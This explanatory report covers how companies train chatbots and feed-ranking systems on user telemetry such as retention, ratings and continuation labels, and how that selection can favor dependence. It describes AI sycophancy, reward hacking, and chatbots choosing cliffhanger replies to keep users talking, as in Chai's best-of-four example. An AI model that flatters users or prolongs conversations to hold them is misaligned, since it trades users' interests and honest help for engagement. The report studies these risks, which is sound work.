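# How AI companies use data from deployed products to train the next version, and how that can select for user dependence

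## How user data from a deployed AI system shapes its next version

Companies that run AI products keep records of how people use them, called field telemetry, and many use these records to decide how the next version should behave. Field telemetry includes ratings, replies, session length and return visits. A user signal is any measurable item in these records, such as a thumbs-up or a visit the next day, that a company uses to judge or train a model. In the selection loop, a company deploys a model, measures user signals, builds the next version to favor the behaviors that scored well, then deploys that version and repeats the process.

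Many of the changes favored by training on user data are ordinary improvements, such as fewer wrong answers. People come back to a chatbot because it helps them, but behaviors such as flattery or pressure to keep talking may also bring them back by making them dependent on it. If helpful behaviors and these other behaviors raise the same score, a company can build flattery into its chatbot without anyone there having wanted it.

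According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week. Releasing an updated model to everyone who uses a product this large can change the tone of many conversations within days.

### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains, for example, that the company further trains ChatGPT on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. It excludes "Temporary" chats and, by default, business customers' data. Business customers who choose to share their data help OpenAI identify usage patterns, measure quality and plan later training. The conversations used to train the next version therefore come mainly from individual users who did not opt out.

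Next, the company turns the log into signals. Some are explicit: a person clicks a thumb, or picks the better of two answers. Others the company infers from behavior, and the plainest of these is retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on chat models, calls retention an industry standard and defines it for a group of new users as

R(k) = (members of the group active k days after joining) ÷ (all members of the group)

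If 1,000 people join and 300 talk to the chatbot on day 30, day-30 retention, R(30), is 0.30. The paper reports that retention plotted against time falls roughly along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so analysts can compare two versions by the line's height and slope.

The text of conversations also contains signals. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes automated classifiers, programs that label conversations by content without a human reading them. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) proposes training on how a conversation unfolds, which doesn't require anyone to click anything. In its analysis, satisfaction dropped most sharply when a user kept pursuing the same request while the model's answers became less relevant.

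The next step is training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence. Engineers start with a model pre-trained to predict text from a huge body of writing, then fine-tune it on ideal responses written by people or earlier models. After that they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The result is a candidate, a trained version that the company is considering for release. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and merges them into a single candidate, so two changes that each looked harmless may be combined for the first time in the merged model.

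The candidate must then pass review gates, which are checks where someone can stop it. In OpenAI's May 2025 account, these included automated test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and safety evaluations, followed by an A/B test with a small number of users. An A/B test gives different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, a difference too big to be luck must come from the model. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

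If the results look good, the company releases the candidate to everyone and starts logging reactions to the new version. By then people have begun to adjust to it. After months of warm replies, someone may mark down a cool one that a newcomer would accept, so each round of data comes from users whom the previous version has already influenced. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

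### Four routes from telemetry to behavior

User data shapes the next version most directly through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people will rate a response. The company trains the reward model on rated responses, then uses it to score far more responses than people could read. The reward model also learns any regularity in the ratings, including a preference for flattery. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a training signal without doing what its designers wanted the signal to measure. For example, a model can earn a thumbs-up by complimenting the user instead of answering well.

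User approval is rarely the only training signal. OpenAI combines it with signals for correctness, safety and other qualities, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that might do no harm at a low weight could outweigh every other signal at a high one. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings to a GPT-4o update. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

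Conversations can also become training examples, which the model then imitates. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit can spread this way. From GPT-5.1 onward, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that staff had designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score responses with creature words above responses without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, however, creature mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI later found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Rewarded responses can be reused as training examples, which makes the model more likely to repeat the habit.

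Staff set the goblin reward, so the case isn't evidence of what users prefer. But the mechanism works the same way wherever a reward comes from, so a conversational style rewarded in chats with one small group of users could spread to conversations with everyone.

A company can also build several finished candidate models and keep the one that does best in an A/B test. This requires no reward model, and the company doesn't need to know why that candidate did best. It can choose settings the same way. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company cut the default thinking time of its GPT-5.2 reasoning model in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses, and made another small cut in February based on testing.

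Finally, product staff sometimes copy a behavior because users liked it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some paying subscribers said they preferred the older model's conversational style and warmth. The company brought GPT-4o back for a time. When it announced the model's final retirement from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) said this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm. People, rather than an algorithm, chose to act on the complaint, and they could have decided otherwise.

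*Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) described a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose which of them would answer. OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. The first two signals come from users, while correctness is a check on the answer itself. If people often left the slow model out of impatience, a router trained only on switching would send that model fewer questions, even those it answered better. Training on correctness as well would favor sending those questions to the slow model.

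OpenAI has since dropped most of this arrangement. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it removed automatic switching from the Free and low-cost Go plans in December 2025, saying it wanted to maximize choice, and by March 2026 paying users could turn it off. By November 2026 most users set the amount of thinking themselves. The Business plan still had a setting for automatic extra thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

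### Useful reliance and dependence

Reliance counts as dependence if the person finds it hard to reduce, if they would not endorse it on reflection, or if it weakens their own judgment, skills or relationships. Heavy use alone is not dependence, and it can be harmless, as when a translator runs every draft past a chatbot but could manage without it and is glad of the hour it saves.

The most discussed form of user dependence is emotional reliance, where a chatbot provides comfort or company in place of other people or activities. The retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 showed how strong the attachment can be. Fortune (2026) estimated that perhaps 100,000 people still used the model every day. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Such attachment is not necessarily dependence. To tell whether it is, one would need to know what the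 chatbot had displaced in the person's life and whether they had tried to cut down.

Users can also defer to an AI system by handing over choices they would want to make themselves, and they may do this without any fondness for the product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the example "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't answer this question, but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons.

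Loss of skill is the hardest form of dependence to notice. A programmer who has not debugged anything without AI for a year may be content and productive until an outage, then discover that they can no longer do it.

Usage logs show that people returned to a chatbot, but not why. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100,000 people to version A and another 100,000 to version B, and after 30 days 30,000 of the first group and 33,000 of the second are still active. Because the assignment was random, the company can conclude that B brought back about 3,000 more people. It can't tell from retention whether B gave better answers or was harder to leave alone. Testing ten times as many users would measure the difference more precisely but still wouldn't explain it.

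Whether someone depends on a product is determined by what they could do without it, or would choose if they thought it over. Usage logs record only what they did with it, so measuring dependence requires asking people, testing them unaided, or taking the product away for a while. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* illustrates the extra work. The researchers identified heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode from message counts alone, but then had to run a pop-up survey, apply classifiers to the conversations, and link the two sets of results by user identifier.

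Retention can even count against good help. A pupil who finally understands fractions has less reason to come back to the tutor.

### How a weak link can add up

The following calculation shows how selecting for retention over several rounds could affect user dependence. The numbers are illustrative, and the correlation in particular is assumed, not measured.

Suppose a company trains five candidate models and ships the one with the highest retention score. Retention and user dependence are each measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the average candidate. The correlation between them is 0.3, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. At this weak correlation, dependence would account for 9% of the variation in retention (0.3² = 0.09), and no reviewer could spot the pattern by looking at five candidates.

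The best of five random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That is how far above average the winner should be on retention. Its expected position on dependence is the correlation times that distance:

0.3 × 1.16 ≈ 0.35

If the next five candidates vary around this winner as the first five varied around the old average, and the company again picks by retention, it can expect dependence to rise by another 0.35 standard deviations. Over five rounds, the expected rise is about 1.7 standard deviations, without anyone choosing or measuring dependence.

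These are averages, and luck matters considerably in the short run. In a single round, the winner has more than a one-in-three chance of being below average on dependence. After five rounds, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that dependence has not increased. After twenty, that chance falls to about one in twenty, because the drift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of luck grows only with its square root. Choosing from more candidates speeds up the drift. The best of ten lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected increase in dependence per round is 0.46 standard deviations.

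This result depends on several assumptions. The candidates must differ from one another independently, since five near-copies of one model offer little to choose from. Each round must also inherit what the last one selected, which won't happen if engineers start again with a new base model and a new training recipe. New variation must keep appearing, and it may not. Beyond some point, more flattery presumably puts people off, and near that point the correlation would shrink or change sign. Finally, if candidates barely differ in how dependent they make people, a difference of 1.7 standard deviations could be too small for any user to notice.

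The cleanest way to avoid selecting for dependence is to measure it directly and reject candidates that score too high. Suppose a company has five candidates, rejects every one that scores above average on dependence, and picks the one with the best retention from the rest. The winner will then be below average on dependence. However, the company will have fewer candidates to choose from, and in about one round in 32 all five will fail.

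A gentler rule subtracts 0.3 times the dependence score from the retention score before ranking the candidates. This reduces the expected drift in dependence to zero and lowers the expected gain in retention only from 1.16 to 1.11. Even if the company's test correlated at only 0.5 with real dependence, subtracting 0.6 times the test score would still cancel the expected drift and leave a gain of about 0.97, provided the test's errors were unrelated to retention.

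In this example, preventing the drift toward dependence gives up little of the retention gain because dependence and retention are only weakly correlated. If the correlation were 0.8 and dependence could be measured perfectly, cancelling the drift would remove 40% of the gain. So a company whose users return mostly out of dependence would lose the most from a gate.

### The case for learning from users

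OpenAI tracks how many people return to ChatGPT each day, week and month, and treats those visits as proof that they find it useful. In an August 2025 statement, the company said that its aim was not to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It wrote that "often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." On this view, OpenAI's interests align with its users', since people who get real help will want more of it and will keep a subscription long term.

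For much of what people do with chatbots, return visits are surely a sign that the product is useful. A person who asks for help with a spreadsheet can see whether the formula works, and will go elsewhere if it keeps failing. Return visits over months may also be a better measure than a rating given on the spot, because a user can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and then leave when the advice turns out badly. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the update it withdrew, and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

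Telemetry also exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and real use helps it find subtle problems of tone that nobody had thought to test for. The goblin investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Without user data, a company would discover such problems later or not at all. In March 2026 OpenAI also reduced a trait that might plausibly hold users' attention, the use of teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's responses, though it gave no reason.

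The argument is weakest on dependence, because people return to products they find hard to give up as well as to products that help them. OpenAI's August statement offers no way to separate the two in the return figures. It does include measures aimed directly at dependence: reminders to take a break in long sessions, new handling of personal decisions, and work on detecting distress after GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of emotional dependency. OpenAI would have little need for these measures if a healthy return rate were enough to show that the product was helping people.

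The favorable view requires the correlation between dependence and retention in the calculation above to be close to zero or negative. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether it is, but its findings on sycophancy hint that the correlation may be positive. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that it had cut sycophancy from 14.5% of replies to under 6% in tests designed to provoke it, and that such cuts can at times lower user satisfaction. Satisfaction is not the same as retention, and a sycophantic reply does not by itself make anyone dependent. But when a cut does lower satisfaction, a company that ranked candidate models by satisfaction alone would keep the more sycophantic one.

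## YouTube and Facebook: ranking changes chosen for engagement

Recommender systems choose and order the videos or posts that each person sees. They went through the selection loop for years before chatbots did, and outsiders know more about how it went because engineers have published papers on these systems, a former Facebook employee released internal documents, and researchers have run experiments on real feeds. For most of their history, recommenders have learned mainly from engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares.

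### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's engineers set its recommendation algorithm to maximize clicks. Views surged, Business Insider reported, but people often switched videos instead of finishing long ones. A fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos of people talking about the match before finding any tennis, and the algorithm would count each of those clicks as a success.

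In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favor viewing time, and it later announced the same change for search. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 account by YouTube, while viewing time rose. In a 2012 post explaining the change, YouTube wrote that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found." YouTube also wrote that longer viewing meant more revenue for video creators.

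Viewers probably benefited from this change, since misleading thumbnails no longer helped a video's ranking as much. But watch time has the same flaw as retention, because it counts an hour that someone regrets as much as an hour they were glad of. Cristos Goodrow, who ran the recommendation system, admitted in the 2021 account that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

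Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described how watch time entered the ranking model. One neural network cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred, and a second puts those in order. The second network learns from past occasions when YouTube showed someone a video. Each click carries a weight equal to the time the person then spent watching, while each showing without a click has a weight of one. The network therefore learns to predict

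odds = (total minutes watched) ÷ (number of showings without a click)

Most showings bring no click, so this is close to the average number of minutes watched per showing. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times. The first has a lurid thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but people leave after 30 seconds, so it totals 50 minutes of watch time. The second gets 40 clicks, and people watch for five minutes each, so it totals 200 minutes. The first video would rank higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by watch time, with a score of 0.21 (200 minutes ÷ 960 showings without a click) against 0.06 (50 ÷ 900).

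This score covers only one video, not what the viewer does next. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that used reinforcement learning to take later behavior into account. It was one of several models that drew up shortlists for YouTube's ranking stage, and it learned to increase the total reward over the next 4 to 10 hours. A recommendation that nobody clicked earned no reward. The model trained continuously on events less than a day old, so what people watched one day could affect what YouTube offered them the next.

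A recommender trained on an earlier recommender's log can learn to favor items that were shown often over items that are better. Chen and colleagues simulated this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old recommender that had favored the worst ones. Without a correction, the new recommender picked each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old one had shown it. The best item was worth ten times as much as the worst but had been shown a tenth as often, so the new recommender picked each about 4.5% of the time. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to responses to items the old recommender had rarely shown, and the new one then learned to pick the best item every time.

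On the live site, the correction nearly tripled the proportion of shortlisted videos from outside the old system's favorites. Viewing time did not change detectably, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which the researchers took as a sign of greater enjoyment. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube recommending many videos at once, increased viewing time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos viewed. Each improvement went into the production system, which then supplied the data for the next experiment.

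Chen and colleagues said they aimed for long-term satisfaction, but the model's reward covered at most ten hours. That reward would not have distinguished a satisfied viewer from someone who watched until three in the morning and resented it all week.

### Satisfaction surveys and AI-written rewards

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". By 2021 it was asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counting only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers and checked its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. This model is close to the reward models used to train chatbots. According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Todd Beaupré told creators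 in 2025 that the company wants to know how viewers feel as well as what they do.

Surveys let people say that a video wasted their time, but they rate one video at a time, so the star ratings don't measure their viewing habits. Someone could give five stars to each of twelve videos in a row and still wish they had stopped after two.

According to YouTube's 2021 account, watch time also rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. This result supports YouTube's side of the argument, because it suggests that the loop does not necessarily reinforce every undesirable trait.

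More recently, YouTube has begun using AI agents to help design the reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes two agents built on Google's Gemini models. The first searches user logs for patterns, writes changes to the recommender, including to the formula that defines a good recommendation, and trains trial versions. The second picks the most promising versions, A/B tests them on live users and ends the tests that look poor. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results.

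One reward formula written by the agents added a signal for whether a user was actively engaging with content on the site. It improved the main measure for one part of YouTube by 0.17% and a measure for YouTube as a whole by 0.05%. The paper doesn't name either measure, so outsiders can't tell how much they reflect satisfaction and how much time spent.

These are small gains, but the agents could run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the old workflow. In the earlier illustrative calculation, picking the best of 100 versions instead of the best of five would roughly double the expected rise in dependence per round, from 0.35 to 0.75 standard deviations. The true effect could be much smaller if the A/B tests are noisy or the versions are similar to each other. The agents' instructions include limits, such as a cap on how far one metric may rise, and a company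 that measured dependence could set a similar cap on it.

### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued that connecting with people was better for well-being than passive watching, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz, in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), reported from internal documents that staff were also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

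The new ranking gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and up to 30 for a substantial comment or a reshare with text. The score also depended on how closely the people involved were connected.

In simplified form, such a system multiplies the chance of each response by its points and adds up the results. The formula doesn't account for whether a comment is friendly. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a comment scores 0.2. A political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a long comment scores 0.65, so it ranks higher.

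Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had turned to harsher attacks because these now reached more people. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook replied that any ranking algorithm risks promoting some objectionable content and that it had staff working to reduce the harm.

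*Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021) describes how Facebook changed the weights. Facebook cut the angry reaction from five points to four in 2018. In 2020 it cut all emoji reactions to one and a half points, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and the love and sad reactions to two. Its data scientists found that after the September change, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

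In 2020, as a safety change, Facebook removed a boost for posts that it expected people to reshare widely, but only for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo reported by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had adopted that metric two years earlier, partly for users' well-being.

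### Does ranking raise use?

People in public debate often conflate three claims about engagement ranking: that it makes people use a product more, gives them things they would not choose, and makes them dependent. The evidence is strongest for the first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment conducted with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on around 40,000 consenting users during the 2020 US election. For three months, some users had feeds that showed the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

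People with chronological feeds spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram than people with the usual algorithm. On Facebook, the group with the usual algorithm spent 73% more time than the average US user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the drop at around half. The gap between the Facebook volunteers and average users did shrink by roughly half, but the volunteers' total time did not.

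In Twitter's internal A/B tests, people also spent more time with its engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. These results are not by themselves evidence against ranking, since people should also spend more time on a feed that puts the best posts first.

The chronological feed was not clearly healthier, either. It showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. It had no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge. Ranking can still affect attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports on a narrower change to the feeds of 1,256 people on X, formerly Twitter. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down for ten days changed how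 people felt about the other party.

### Do people want what the ranking picks?

To answer this, researchers have to ask people about particular posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

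Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political tweets it chose less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its selection as a whole made people feel worse about their political opponents.

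The algorithm's feed made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. The result weakens the case for treating return visits as proof of a good experience.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same tweets (about twenty per person), ranked by what each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want would therefore fix some faults of engagement ranking but could make others worse.

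The study is therefore evidence that Twitter's ranking departed from users' stated preferences for political content, but not for the feed as a whole. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and each rating recorded a reaction to one tweet at one moment. The study also didn't ask whether people were using Twitter more than they wanted to, which could be true even if they enjoyed every post.

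### Does ranking create dependence?

*Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019), a Facebook study, combined a survey of 20,000 users with records of their activity. It estimated that at most 3.1% of US users had problematic use, meaning use they felt seriously affected their sleep, work or relationships. *Is Facebook Bad for You? It Is for About 360 Million Users, Company Surveys Suggest* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported a much larger estimate from Facebook's internal surveys, in which about one in eight users reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The surveys covered different populations and used different thresholds, which may explain much of the gap. Facebook objected that problematic use is not the same as addiction, and that people also report it with television and smartphones.

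That objection is fair about clinical terms, but someone who loses sleep over Facebook and can't cut back is dependent on it, with or without a diagnosis. Even the lower estimate would include millions of Americans.

These surveys don't show what caused the problem. People who reported it were more likely to be going through something like a breakup, which might have driven them to Facebook. They spent more time on the platform, especially at night, but a smaller share of it on the News Feed and a larger share on profiles. If feed ranking were the main cause, one would expect the opposite, though ranking could still have helped form the habit. Experiments on digital addiction and notifications, discussed later with other long tests, come closer to identifying the cause.

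US courts have also taken up addictive design. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million. The companies asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favor, and a judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both then appealed, NewsRadio WFLA reported in July (*Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, and Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not social media.

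The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers judge how similar claims might fare. Another major US case against Meta opened in August 2026. Damages could reach $1 trillion, according to *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accused Meta of putting growth above safety for years, but warned readers to think about what they were applauding in the March verdicts. One problem with the verdicts is that design and content are hard to separate, since endless scrolling wouldn't keep anyone on a feed of dull posts. The Los Angeles verdict is also limited as scientific evidence. A civil jury decides whether a product more likely than not caused one person's harm, and this jury considered the platforms' design as a whole, so it didn't separate ranking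 from features such as autoplay and notifications.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It suggested switching off infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok called the findings false and meritless and said it would challenge them. If the Commission confirms the findings, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

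The signs the Commission listed are usage data that companies routinely collect from deployed products. A company that trains on how often people open its app could use the same data to find people who open it 80 times a day and ask them whether they want to open it that often.

There is good experimental evidence that ranking increases use, and mixed evidence that it departs from what people say they want. The evidence that ranking creates dependence comes from surveys, court claims and a regulator's interpretation of usage patterns. Some people do depend on these platforms, but it is still unclear how much of that dependence comes from ranking rather than from notifications, friends or trouble elsewhere in their lives.

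### How chatbots differ

A recommender selects material that other people made. When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, angry posts lost a boost, but people could still find them. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on user signals selects for how readily it agrees, how warmly it responds, and whether it ends with a question that invites another message. These habits can appear in any conversation, whether it is about tax or loneliness. They are also harder to remove, because no single weight in the model corresponds to flattery the way one number in Facebook's formula corresponded to anger.

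The feedback loop for chatbots also has fewer people in it. The Polish party's staff had to notice that attacks spread further and then decide to write more of them, and they could have refused. Training changes a chatbot's behavior directly, so no writer has to make that choice.

Researchers will also find chatbots harder to test. Guess and colleagues could compare Facebook's algorithm with a chronological feed, which depended much less on engagement data. A chatbot has no equivalent baseline, because training shapes how every version responds. An experiment can only compare one trained version with another, and the control may already encourage dependence.

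## Chai and Meta AI: chatbots trained on signs that users will return

Chai Research and Meta have each published a detailed account of using people's behavior to improve a chatbot. Chai's app lets people chat with characters that other users have created, while Meta ran its experiment on Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. Both companies wanted people to come back, but retention takes days or weeks to observe, and even then a company can't tell which messages brought someone back. So each company picked a signal it could observe sooner. Chai mainly used whether people kept talking and Meta used whether they left a heart, and these signals favor opposite ways of ending a conversation.

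### How Chai labeled its conversations

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. The app's characters played friends, mentors or fictional figures, and the researchers argued that such chatbots should above all be engaging and entertaining.

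Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took labels from things users did anyway. The most important was the continuation label. In a conversation with n chatbot replies, reply number i gets the label

yᵢ = 1 if n − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

Here n − i is the number of messages the user sent after that reply, and K is the number of further messages the researchers required before they counted a reply as engaging. (The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, but the accompanying explanation gives this rule.)

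Suppose the chatbot replies four times and then the user leaves. Three user messages follow the first reply, two follow the second, one follows the third and none follow the fourth. With K = 1, the labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. With K = 2, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The team found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and that raising K further didn't help.

This label counts every ending as a failure. A reply gets a 0 whether the user stopped because it was dull or because their train arrived. Over the 50 million partial conversations in Chai's dataset, the effect of outside interruptions should average out, since they can follow any kind of reply. The low scores for farewells won't average out, because farewells come at the end of conversations. A model trained on this label can therefore learn to treat saying good night as a bad reply.

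Chai tried two other labels. The retry label was 0 for any reply that the user asked the app to regenerate and 1 for the rest. The other label came from star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum, so they did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones.

### Choosing the best of four replies

The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which estimated the probability that a reply would get a 1. They built it on GPT-2, an older language model. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of drafts.

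Suppose a user writes that they should get to bed. The chatbot drafts four replies: a plain good night, a promise to talk tomorrow, a joke about how early it is, and an offer to reveal a secret first. If the reward model scores these 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the user sees the offer of a secret. These scores are invented, but the continuation label could produce similar ones without anyone at the company asking for cliffhangers.

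The chatbot's weights (its parameters) stayed the same throughout the experiment. The chatbot drafted all four replies, and the reward model only determined which one the user saw. This limits how far the method can change a chatbot, because the reward model can't pick a reply that the chatbot never drafts. The team stayed with four drafts. Using 16 instead lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but computing costs rise with the number of drafts, and an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

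### What kept people talking and what brought them back

Irvine and colleagues first measured conversation length in A/B tests that usually lasted twelve hours. They then tested promising reward models for retention by following at least 10,000 new users in each group for thirty days. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 70% in average conversation length and more than 30% in retention. The largest gain in length among the detailed results is about 54%, and part of it came from switching to a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J. The retention gain is relative, so a day-30 retention of 10% would rise to about 13%. The paper doesn't give the actual retention rates.

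One thirty-day test compared three reward models with the unfiltered chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The gap between the first two rows is about twice their combined margin, while the gap between the last two is within it. Avoiding replies that users rejected seems to have raised retention more than prolonging conversations did.

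This offers limited support for the view that people return to a chatbot because it is good, since users can reject a reply for many reasons. They might retry because a sentence is clumsy, or because a character disagrees with them or turns down an advance. A reward model that favors replies users are less likely to retry could make the chatbot both more competent and more compliant.

The conversation-length figures leave out the people who talked most. On October 25, 2022, Chai logged 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, which is over 6,000 conversations, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers counted only conversations with at most 100 messages. This was reasonable, because a few very long conversations can distort an average, but it meant that the average would not have changed if a new reward model had turned 500-message conversations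 into 1,000-message ones.

The study also shows why a company would want to keep retraining on user conversations. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added only about 5. Users supply that data by chatting, so a chatbot that keeps them talking produces more data for the next reward model. The researchers planned a "data fly-wheel" that would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

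### Chai since the study

Chai began changing the chatbot's weights soon afterward. According to Chai's timeline, in May 2023 it deployed a model trained by reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends." The next month it released a larger reward model, trained on 100 million user signals to reduce retries and lengthen sessions. Chai credits newer training methods, adopted in March 2024 and March 2025, with raising engagement by 20% and 15%.

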